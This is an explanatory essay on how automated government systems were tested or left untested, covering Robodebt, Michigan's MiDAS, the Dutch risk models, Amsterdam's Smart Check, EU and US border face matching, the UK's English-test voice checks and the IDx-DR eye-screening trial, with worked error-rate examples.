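The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's income test. Assume a simplified one, with a full benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100:

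benefit due = 500 − 0.5 × (income − 100)

| | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435 for a person who had declared everything correctly.

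Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same income test, suppose someone on benefits all year earns A$200 in every second fortnight and declares none of it. Their benefit should have been A$50 lower in each of those 13 fortnights, so they owe A$650. Their average income is A$100 a fortnight, which does not reduce the benefit, so the software would find no debt. The DSS officials had warned in November 2014 that debts based on averaging could be too low as well as too high.

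A functional test would not reveal either error, because the software does the division correctly.

### What the Robodebt pilot measured

DHS ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme in 2015. Staff did the work the software would later do but, like the software, they used the tax office figures to raise a debt when someone did not respond.

The clearest surviving result from the pilots is that only about 40% of people made contact. Some of the others had moved house since they last claimed, and some no longer checked their government account. The scheme's main protection against false debts was the claimant's chance to correct the figures. If six in ten people never replied, most would go without that protection.

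A response rate does not measure how many of the debts were correct. To find that out, staff would have needed fortnightly pay records for a sample of people, including those who did not reply. According to the Royal Commission, DHS went ahead without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual version. Nobody had tested the online screens with users, and DHS did not plan to do so until 2017.

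In September 2016, DHS went from a limited release of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. A staged rollout requires each step to depend on the results of the last, but DHS had expanded the scheme in steps without that condition. The letters left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging. The pilot's response rate had roughly predicted this.

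Some of those people had replied and confirmed that the annual figure was correct, as instructed in the letter. They did not know that the software would then spread it over fortnights when they had not worked.

The Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and reported that the scheme's business rules accurately reflected law and policy. Ministers cited this report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Meanwhile, some tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS corrected those cases but kept using the method. An outside law firm told DSS in a draft in August 2018 that the method was not permissible, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it.

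The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. It accepted a Federal Court declaration to the same effect when it settled a test case that month. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

### Michigan's MiDAS

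The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency $47 million. For nearly two years after its launch in 2013, it made fraud findings without active human oversight. According to the allegations that a federal appeals court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the software spread a claimant's quarterly income evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income, then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and treated failure to reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud.

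A later review of cases the computer had decided found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). Some of the people in those cases may still have been overpaid, since fraud also requires intent, and a discrepancy in wage records doesn't prove that someone lied.

Most of the evidence about what Michigan tested before launch is indirect. State records described by Government Technology point to a major fault in how MiDAS imported data, so it often accused people based on incomplete information. A functional test with complete, invented claims would not catch such a fault. To find it, staff would need to compare the data in MiDAS with the original files for real claims.

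The agency could also have checked a random sample of 20 fraud findings by hand. If 93% of all findings were wrong, about 19 of the 20 would be wrong, and the chance that fewer than half would be wrong is negligible. This check requires no statistical expertise and would have taken a few investigators perhaps a week.

Officials had other warnings after launch. They used MiDAS without human review until August 2015, although the records suggest that they should have known about the data fault more than a year earlier. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure does not give the error rate for all decisions, but it was low enough to justify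 checking a random sample of them.

MiDAS flagged 40,000 people who had made valid claims, and the state paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, Bridge Michigan reported. The agency's director cited the 93% figure as a reason to buy new software in a letter to the state's auditor general that described a $78 million replacement (Dale, 2023).

### Two Dutch risk models

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for closer checks. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

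This input might have made the model look better in a test against past records. If officials had investigated foreign parents more often, those records would show more errors by them, even if foreign and Dutch parents made mistakes equally often.

Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The risk model selected some of these families, but much of the financial damage came from how officials read the law. They often demanded a whole year's benefit back from parents who could not account for a small part of their costs. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

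The other Dutch system, SyRI, combined records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Unlike Robodebt, it had a specific legal basis approved by parliament. But in February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

The court ruled against SyRI without needing to know how often it was wrong. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise avoid detection. The judges therefore could not verify how the system worked or whether it discriminated, and they found that the law lacked the safeguards to justify the intrusion on privacy. They counted the secrecy against the government, whereas the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had accepted a secret formula as long as judges received a written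 warning.

### Food assistance in the United States: a pilot required by law

US federal law requires stronger evidence for the computer systems behind the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. States run the programme, but the federal government pays part of their administrative costs, including software. In 2008, Congress made adequate testing a condition for new systems, and the Department of Agriculture set out the details in a rule in January 2014.

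A state must first submit a test plan. It has to test the software's components separately and together, check its performance under load, and have the staff who will use the system try it out. The department must agree with the results before the state can begin a pilot.

The pilot must run the complete system on the full, real caseload of a limited area. It lasts until the office is operating routinely, usually at least three months, because a shorter pilot might not show whether early problems come from staff still learning the system or from a lasting defect. The state then sends its evaluation to the department and needs the department's approval for the wider launch to keep receiving federal funding. The law also calls for a plan to test how the system affects eligible households' access to the programme and the accuracy of payments.

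A Robodebt-style pilot that recorded only how many people replied would not meet this standard. But the rule sets no minimum accuracy for the pilot, so much depends on what the department's staff will accept.

SNAP also has a baseline error rate, which most welfare programmes lack. Each month, states fully review a random sample of cases to measure how often they pay the wrong amount. In the 2024 fiscal year, overpayments and underpayments together came to 10.93% of benefits nationally. A state that introduces new software can compare its error rate before and after, although changes in policy or staffing may also affect the figure.

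The rule did not stop Rhode Island from launching a combined system for SNAP, Medicaid and other benefits statewide in September 2016. Federal officials had warned the state against going ahead without an adequate live pilot. Applications piled up, and many households waited past the legal deadline for food assistance. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the state within months.

The rule served as a warning, but it could not stop the launch. The department's main sanction is to withhold money, which happens only after the damage is done and may leave a state with less to spend on repairs. A 2025 law also cut the federal share of SNAP's administrative costs from 50% to 25% from October 2026, so the threat is now smaller. From October 2027, the same law will make many states with high error rates pay part of the benefits, which should give them a stronger reason to seek accurate software.

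There is less evidence about how often the rule has prevented a failure. Measuring its effect would require comparing error rates and delays after launches with and without a full pilot.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran a more careful pilot than any law required for Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers already made this choice. An investigation could involve bank statements, an interview or a home visit, and more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of incorrect applications. It estimated that it would save €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 residents would avoid debt collection.

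The city began designing the model in 2019. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose calculations staff could inspect.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city acknowledged that the label was partly subjective. The model was learning to predict past investigators' judgments about a group that looked very different from ordinary applicants.

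#### Who approved it and who objected

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to exclude age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

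The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it for a decision.

#### Tests before the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This gave better evidence than comparing the model's flags with the old labels, and no applicant had a needless home visit as a result.

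The results were poor. Compared with Western applicants, those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the original model that show how much the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the measure:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
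| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and one is worse for Dutch applicants. As in the dispute over COMPAS, the measures conflict because the groups' underlying rates differ. According to the labels, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation (the third row divided by the fourth).

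Amsterdam chose to equalise the third, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, a baseline few agencies collect. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals.

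To correct the model, developers gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more to those whose applications had not. They did the opposite for Western applicants. On the test data, this almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. It also widened a gap that the city had not looked for, between parents caring for children full-time and everyone else.

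Internal tests suggested that the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model was better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating, and that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry now lists the model as "out of use" but still contains both claims.

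#### What the pilot found

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The city judged the model on whether it was free of bias and detected problems better than caseworkers.

The model failed on both counts because it led to more investigations instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at picking out the right applications. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

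The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases needed investigation, a much higher share than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold above 0.56. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

Some of the 22% difference between women and men may have been due to chance. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women applied and that the model wrongly flagged 160 people, a tenth of the total. The difference would then be about 88 women to 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. A pilot of this size can detect a large bias but can't reliably measure a moderate one, especially in smaller groups such as migrant women.

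Accounts also differ on how good the comparison with caseworkers was. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process and the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the city had to compare the model with caseworkers' earlier results, and the applications may have changed since then.

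Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that the city was going back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. That is a fair criticism of what happened next, since the city repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. But no one had shown that the model was any better, and keeping it would have meant more investigations of people who had done nothing wrong.

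### Unlawful policy and accuracy tests

There is good evidence for the argument that these welfare systems failed because the policy behind them was unlawful or unjust, which no accuracy test would catch. Before anyone had built the software, DSS had advice that averaging was probably unlawful. The Dutch court ruled against SyRI without an error rate. In the childcare scandal, a more accurate model would still have sent families into a system that could take back a year's benefit over a small mistake.

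Robodebt supports the argument less than it first seems to, because its legal defect and its inaccuracy had the same cause. The law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, which income averaging did not measure. Comparing the averages with payslips would have exposed both problems. Peter Whiteford, a social security expert quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, said it had long been known that many people on benefits do not have stable earnings throughout the year.

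If the Ombudsman had checked 100 debts against pay records, the result would also not have depended on what officials said about old emails. It would have been harder to explain away than the 2014 legal advice, which used the words "may not". When the Ombudsman asked about that advice, officials claimed that DHS had since changed the plan to give people a chance to correct their income data, but the plan had always included this.

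But an accuracy test would not have been enough. If averaging had given the right debt for 95% of people, the department would still have had no proof that any particular person owed money, and the law required proof. A high accuracy rate might even have made officials less willing to listen to the lawyers.

The argument fits MiDAS and Smart Check poorly. Michigan was entitled to pursue people who committed unemployment fraud, but it accused people who hadn't. Smart Check passed its legal and ethical reviews, and the city learned that the system did not work well enough only after trying it on live applications. The system's bias also reversed, which a lawyer could not have predicted.

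In Australia, the evidence also failed to reach the people who could have refused the scheme. DSS had the legal advice and DHS had the figure of 13.06%, but the budget proposal that went to Cabinet mentioned neither. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that departments attach any legal advice on that question. It also wanted the assumptions behind savings estimates documented and given to the finance department. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process.

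The Royal Commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use, and called for testing that puts recipients first. None of its 57 recommendations specifically requires an agency to compare a system's decisions with correctly decided cases before launch. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's later voluntary checklist covers testing.

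## Visa and border systems from 2014: what was tested and what was taken on trust

In 2014, the UK Home Office began cancelling students' visas because voice-recognition checks indicated that they had cheated in an English test. It waited two years before asking an independent expert whether the checks were reliable. The European Union and the United States were more demanding about cameras that match travellers' faces to their documents, and both set numerical accuracy requirements before putting them into full use.

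### False matches and false non-matches

A face-matching system compares a live photo of a traveller with a stored one, such as the picture on a passport's chip. It calculates a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a set threshold. A false match lets through someone using another person's identity, while a false non-match rejects a traveller who is telling the truth.

false match rate = impostor attempts accepted ÷ all impostor attempts

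false non-match rate = genuine attempts rejected ÷ all genuine attempts

Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. Suppose a vendor runs 10,000 impostor attempts and 10,000 genuine ones through the same software:

| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Genuine travellers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 (1%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| 70 | 5 (0.05%) | 80 (0.8%) |
| 80 | 0 | 400 (4%) |

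The vendor could truthfully advertise a false match rate of zero or a false non-match rate of 0.2%, but the system could not achieve both at the same threshold. An approving body therefore has to limit both rates at a single threshold.

EU law does this for the Entry/Exit System (EES), a database that records when visitors from outside the EU enter and leave the Schengen area and calculates how long they may stay. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) requires the system to reject fewer than 1% of genuine travellers when comparing faces, and fewer than 0.5% when comparing fingerprints, at a false match rate of 0.05%. The imaginary software would pass at a threshold of 70.

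Because impostors are rare, even a system that meets these limits would mostly reject genuine travellers. If 100 of a million travellers were impostors and the system just met the limits for faces, only about 1% of the people it rejected would be impostors. This is tolerable if an officer then looks at the passport, which takes a few minutes.

Searching a whole database for one person is harder than checking a single claimed identity. At a false match rate of 0.05% per comparison, comparing one face with 10,000 strangers would produce about five false matches. For these searches, the EU allows a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the system must miss fewer than 1% of registered travellers when it uses faces and fingerprints together.

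The decision also requires eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, to measure accuracy at least once a month on a representative sample of real crossings from each country.

To count false matches, eu-LISA compares a traveller's photo or fingerprints with those of randomly chosen strangers. This probably understates the risk from real impostors, who can choose a passport whose owner looks like them. Calculating the false non-match rate also requires assuming that every traveller in the "genuine" group is genuine, which nobody can be certain of.

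### US biometric exit and the missing photos

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses face matching to confirm that foreign visitors have left the country. A camera at the boarding gate photographs passengers, and CBP's software compares each photo with a gallery of pictures of the people booked on that flight. The gallery's small size helps keep false matches rare.

CBP tried the system at nine airports in 2017. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that it could match 98% of passengers at departure gates (DHS OIG, 2018). But CBP could confirm the identities of only 85% of the passengers it processed, because networks were unreliable, the agency lacked dedicated staff, and late flights left less time for boarding.

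A formal test followed in May and June 2019, run by an independent team within CBP against requirements that the agency had already set. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a report by Congress's audit office, gives the results:

| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers correctly matched | At least 90% | 98% |
| Travellers incorrectly matched | At most 0.1% | 0.0092% |
| Eligible travellers photographed | At least 97% | About 80% |

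Out of 1,000 eligible travellers, the cameras would photograph about 800 and the software would match 784 of them. The other 216 would leave without a biometric record, only 16 of them because the software failed to match a photo, so perfect software would still have left about 200 without a record.

Cameras broke down at all three airports that the testers visited. Systems at some gates were configured incorrectly. Airline staff also waved some passengers, including families and people in wheelchairs, past the camera to speed up boarding. GAO's own investigators watched five flights, and on one of them the software could not match about a quarter of the passengers, even after repeated attempts. CBP traced the problem to the cameras and the lighting at the gate.

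The test team recommended standards for the airlines' cameras. CBP declined, saying that it did not want to dictate what equipment airlines bought and that the capture rate would improve as staff and passengers got used to the process. Participation was voluntary, and CBP wanted more airlines to join.

A separate official, the department's director of test and evaluation, reviewed the results and asked what the system was for. The original requirements had included identifying people who had overstayed and helping officers act against travellers wanted by law enforcement, but CBP had since assigned those tasks to other systems. The director found no clear, measurable benefit to officers' work at airports. This would normally have led to a rating of "not operationally effective", but the director created a new category, "potential to be operationally effective", because more reliable departure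 records might help the government find overstayers later. The department's leaders approved full deployment in December 2019.

GAO recommended a plan to meet the 97% requirement. CBP agreed, then dropped the requirement, and the department approved the revised document in November 2022. The updates to GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) list the recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented". CBP's explanation was reasonable. It had set the figure in 2017, when it thought it might own and operate the cameras itself. Congress had also ordered a biometric exit system, so rejecting this one outright would have been difficult. Still, CBP had set three numerical requirements in advance and removed the only one the system failed to meet.

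CBP's monitoring had a similar gap. Analysts checked two randomly chosen flights per airport each week, so poor lighting in one terminal could go unnoticed for weeks. CBP learned about the bad flight from GAO, even though its own system could already send automatic alerts. It has since introduced automated performance reports. CBP's internal analysis found negligible differences in accuracy by age, gender and nationality, but it could not test for differences by race or ethnicity because it had no data on either.

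### The Entry/Exit System in 2026

The EES started on 12 October 2025. Countries first had to register at least 10% of eligible travellers, then at least 35% from 9 January 2026, and all of them by 10 April, according to Biometric Update's *EES rollout is a 'mess,' say experts* (2026). The law set the stages by date. Travel organisations warned during the second stage of serious problems at airports, but the third began on schedule, and the European Commission's *Entry/Exit System* page describes the system as fully operational from 10 April.

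According to EUbusiness' *EU Entry/Exit System fully operational at Schengen borders*, the system had by then recorded more than 52 million entries and exits and over 27,000 refusals of entry, and registering a traveller took 70 seconds on average. These figures do not show how accurate the matching was. Officers refuse entry for many reasons, and an impostor the system accepts is not counted as a refusal.

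In its review of the first six months, the Commission said the system worked efficiently overall but countries needed to collect better-quality biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction*. A blurred photo taken at registration can cause false non-matches on later visits. In preliminary study results described in Biometric Update's *eu-LISA takes on maintenance responsibilities for OFIQ*, a free, open-source program for rating image quality predicted matching accuracy significantly better than the quality check supplied by the contractor that built the matching system.

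The public cannot easily tell whether the EES meets its accuracy limits. eu-LISA's quarterly report for January to March 2026 mainly covers refusals, changes to authorised stays and travellers exempt from fingerprinting. Calculating how long travellers stay is one of the system's main purposes, but the first report in the series left out overstayers because, according to eu-LISA, the calculation tools could not yet provide reliable figures.

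Summer crowds then tested the procedures. In July, nine countries asked the EU to ease the checks, according to *Nine European countries urge EU to ease EES border checks* (Euronews, 2026). *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reported that authorities were switching the system off when too many travellers arrived, and so collecting no biometrics. Until 6 September, countries could suspend biometric collection for up to six hours at a time. *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY* (Corry, 2026) cited early reports that waits averaged 13 minutes on the day this permission expired, though queues in Prague reached two and a half hours.

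The port of Dover had not begun biometric checks by the next day, according to Rowland's *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today* (2026). A week later, officials in Brussels informally allowed nine countries to delay full checks indefinitely, after insisting that there would be no extension, according to Liang's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks* (2026) reported that France, Germany and Italy were among them.

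The system may still meet its accuracy limits for the travellers it checks. But a false non-match rate excludes people whose faces and fingerprints nobody collects, much as the 98% match rate in the United States excluded the fifth of travellers whom the cameras missed. The EU's target of zero failed registrations covers only biometrics of insufficient quality, so it doesn't count travellers who cross when officers have switched the system off.

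### Voice recognition and the English test

In February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* showed organised cheating at two British test centres for the TOEIC, an English test that many foreign students took to qualify for a visa. Stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates, and supervisors read out the answers to multiple-choice questions. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that produced the test, then checked recordings of every TOEIC speaking test taken for UK immigration since 2011.

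The software looked for the same voice under more than one name, which would suggest a professional stand-in. It flagged 88% of 66,471 tests. Two trained listeners then independently checked each flagged recording. They confirmed 58% of the matches and rejected the rest because they had at least some doubt. ETS also reviewed the pattern at each test centre and reclassified some results to fit it, so a candidate's result could depend partly on where they took the test.

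ETS classified 33,663 of the UK tests (58%) as "invalid", meaning that it saw clear evidence of cheating, and 22,476 (39%) as "questionable". It cleared only 2,222. The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results where it could identify them. People with questionable results could keep their visas but had to take another test to extend them.

#### What the Home Office asked

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) found that five civil servants went to the United States in June 2014 to learn about the process and listen to a small number of recordings. None had expertise in voice recognition, and they relied on ETS's assurance that the technology was suitable. Government lawyers advised that the evidence was strong enough to act on without an expert review.

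ETS had never used voice recognition on the TOEIC before. It ran no pilot and had no control group, such as recordings from people known to have taken their own tests. Without a control group, nobody could say how often the software and the listeners together would wrongly flag an honest candidate.

The first expert review came from the opposing side in 2015, when the National Union of Students hired an expert for a court case. The expert suggested that the software might misclassify between 1% and 20% of recordings and that human listeners might be wrong up to 30% of the time. The expert estimated that up to 2,000 people could have been wrongly identified.

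In 2016 the Home Office commissioned its own expert, who estimated that well below 1% of those accused were innocent, or fewer than about 350 people. The expert started from the 2% error rate in a pilot with a different ETS test, the TOEFL, and assumed that the same rate applied to the TOEIC. The expert also assumed that the listeners had removed most of the errors, since they were strict enough to reject 42% of the software's matches.

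That rejection rate may mean that the listeners were careful and gave candidates the benefit of the doubt. It may also mean that the software performed much worse on the TOEIC than in the TOEFL pilot, in which case the 2% was the wrong starting point. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate the listeners were, and neither had heard many of the recordings.

ETS could have estimated the listeners' false match rate with little extra work by secretly mixing in 500 pairs of recordings known to come from different people and counting how many the listeners wrongly confirmed as matches.

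#### The wrong recording

Even perfect voice matching would not have proved that a particular student cheated, because it could show that two recordings contained the same voice but not that ETS had filed each recording under the right name. Some students obtained their recordings and found that the voice was not theirs. Either a stand-in had taken the test, or someone had attached the wrong file. The recordings lacked their original time, date and location stamps, and criminals had run some of the centres that created them. In July 2016, experts for both sides said that, for this reason, they could not be completely confident in ETS's data.

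One student said the Home Office's letter placed his test in Leicester when he had taken it in London. He had bank records showing he was in London that day, but officials replied that he could still have used a stand-in.

There is strong evidence that many people cheated. Of the invalid tests, 92% had scores that indicated fluent English, compared with 28% for cleared candidates. By 2019, courts had convicted 25 people involved in the organised fraud. The auditors accepted that cheating had probably been widespread, but this doesn't show which individuals were guilty. They also found that about 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scored below the level required for study, which would be an odd result if a professional stand-in had taken the test.

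In 2016, a tribunal criticised the Home Office's witnesses for their lack of expertise but decided that the evidence as a whole was "narrowly" sufficient to require the accused students to show they were innocent. The following year, the department's representatives conceded in court that neither its expert's report nor ETS's classification could prove on its own that a person had cheated.

By March 2019, at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, including about 2,500 who were forcibly removed, though some may have left for unrelated reasons. Tribunals had heard around 12,500 appeals, and individuals had won about 40% of those decided for either side. That share is not an error rate, because most people appealed on human rights grounds and could win if, for example, they had a British child.

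### The visa streaming tool

By 2015 at the latest, the Home Office was also using software to rate visa applicants' risk as red, amber or green, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). Officials still made the decisions. The BBC reported that the controversy centred on the use of nationality in the ratings.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court, arguing that it was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational under common law (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020). Their barristers at Monckton Chambers (2020) also argued that the tool encouraged confirmation bias, because officials relied on its ratings when they decided cases.

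If that argument is right, the tool would look accurate even if its ratings were random. Officials would examine red applications more suspiciously and refuse more of them, so a comparison of ratings with decisions would seem to show that red applicants often deserve refusal. The Home Office could have tested this by hiding the rating from officials in a random sample of cases and comparing the refusal rates with those in other cases. The Dane County trial used much the same design for its risk score.

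The Home Office suspended the tool on 7 August 2020, before a court could rule. The department rejected the campaigners' description of the tool as racist but promised to reconsider the use of nationality. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that it planned to complete a redesign by 30 October and to assess how the new process would affect equality and data protection. Such assessments can expose an unjustified use of nationality, but they don't necessarily measure whether refused applicants would have broken the rules.

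### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department limited what its software could do. In 2018 it began using models to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India, and in 2022 it extended the approach to other countries. The models are trained on officers' past decisions. They can mark a straightforward application as meeting the eligibility criteria but cannot refuse anyone, and an officer still checks the applicant for security and other concerns. The department also published an impact assessment, a questionnaire in which it rated the risks of its own system.

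This design prevents the software from refusing an honest applicant by itself, but the models can still copy officers' habits when choosing which applications get quick approval. If officers were once too suspicious of applicants from a certain region, the models would send those applicants to the slower queue more often, and a test against past decisions would not reveal the problem.

### Estimating an asylum seeker's age

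In July 2025, Britain's Home Office announced that it would test facial age estimation software on asylum seekers who say they are under 18. It hoped to introduce the software during 2026 if further testing went well. A mistaken estimate can place a child in accommodation with adults, or an adult with children.

As with face matching, the threshold determines whom the errors affect. Suppose the software's estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of three years. If officials treat everyone with an estimated age of 18 or over as an adult, they will misclassify about 37% of people who have just turned 17. Raising the threshold to 22 would reduce this to about 5%, but officials would then treat about 75% of people who have just turned 20 as children. A vendor's average error in years does not show whether either error rate is acceptable.

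Developers can test the software on people with reliable birth records. Many young asylum seekers have none, and months of hardship may have made them look older. A good result on passport photos would therefore be weak evidence that the software is accurate for people whose ages officials dispute.

### Do visible errors explain the difference?

One explanation for the gap between gates and visa decisions is that a gate's mistakes are visible the same day. If the software rejects a genuine traveller, an officer can check the passport and record the error within minutes. A wrongly refused visa applicant stays at home, so nobody learns whether they would have obeyed the rules. Courts likewise can't learn how defendants they keep in jail would have behaved if released.

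This explains part of the difference, but false matches at a gate are not visible either, because an impostor who gets through has no reason to report it. The EU can estimate the rate because its rules require eu-LISA to simulate impostors by comparing travellers with strangers. ETS could have done the same with voices, so the lack of a measured error rate in the English-test case was a choice.

The explanation fits visa refusals better. Even complete records of who overstays would cover only the people a government had let in. The government could test whether officials decide consistently by giving two of them the same files. But it would have to admit some of the applicants it would normally refuse to find out how they would behave.

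Measuring an error also does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. CBP knew that its cameras had missed about a fifth of travellers, and it abandoned the target. European governments could see the queues at their borders, and many responded by collecting fewer biometrics. Airline staff bypassed CBP's cameras partly to avoid delays, although CBP officials had argued that wanting to avoid delays gave airlines an incentive to make the cameras work.

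The Home Office analysed why it had lost the first 385 English-test appeals that went against it, up to September 2016. In 17% of them the person had proved their innocence, and in another 57% the department had failed to prove cheating. Despite these findings, it did not carry out a similar analysis of the thousands of appeals that followed, and it told the auditors that the risk to innocent people was low, citing its expert.

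## Medical AI from 2018: what US clearance requires

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in US medicine allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker had tested the software under real conditions before anyone relied on the results, which ETS did not do with its voice checks. Few medical AI products have had evidence this strong, and some software that influences treatment doesn't need FDA review.

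### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx, a company in Iowa, designed its software for primary care offices, which these patients already visit. A staff member photographs each retina twice, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist.

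*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports on 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, who enrolled at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. Staff at the practices, who had no experience of photographing eyes, took the photographs after four hours of training. If the software rejected the pictures as too poor, staff tried again, and after three failures they used drops to widen the patient's pupils.

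A professional photographer then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and a scan that showed the thickness of the retina. Three experts at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's result, and their majority view became the reference standard. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

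To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The researchers also set higher targets, which they had discussed with the FDA.

| | Minimum to rule out | Higher target | Result (95% confidence interval) | If the software was wrong about every patient without a reference grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 80.7% |
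| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 89.8% |

The software passed both formal tests. Its measured sensitivity was also above the higher target of 85%, but the confidence interval extends below 85%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is that high.

Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them, including all 16 with the most advanced form. It wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621. It gave no result for another 33 patients because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. Under the product's instructions, clinicians should retest or refer such patients.

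About 73% of the positive results were correct, but the researchers had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to make sure they had enough cases. In a clinic where one patient in ten had the disease, only about half of the positive results would be correct. A false alarm does little harm because it leads to an eye examination that guidelines recommend anyway.

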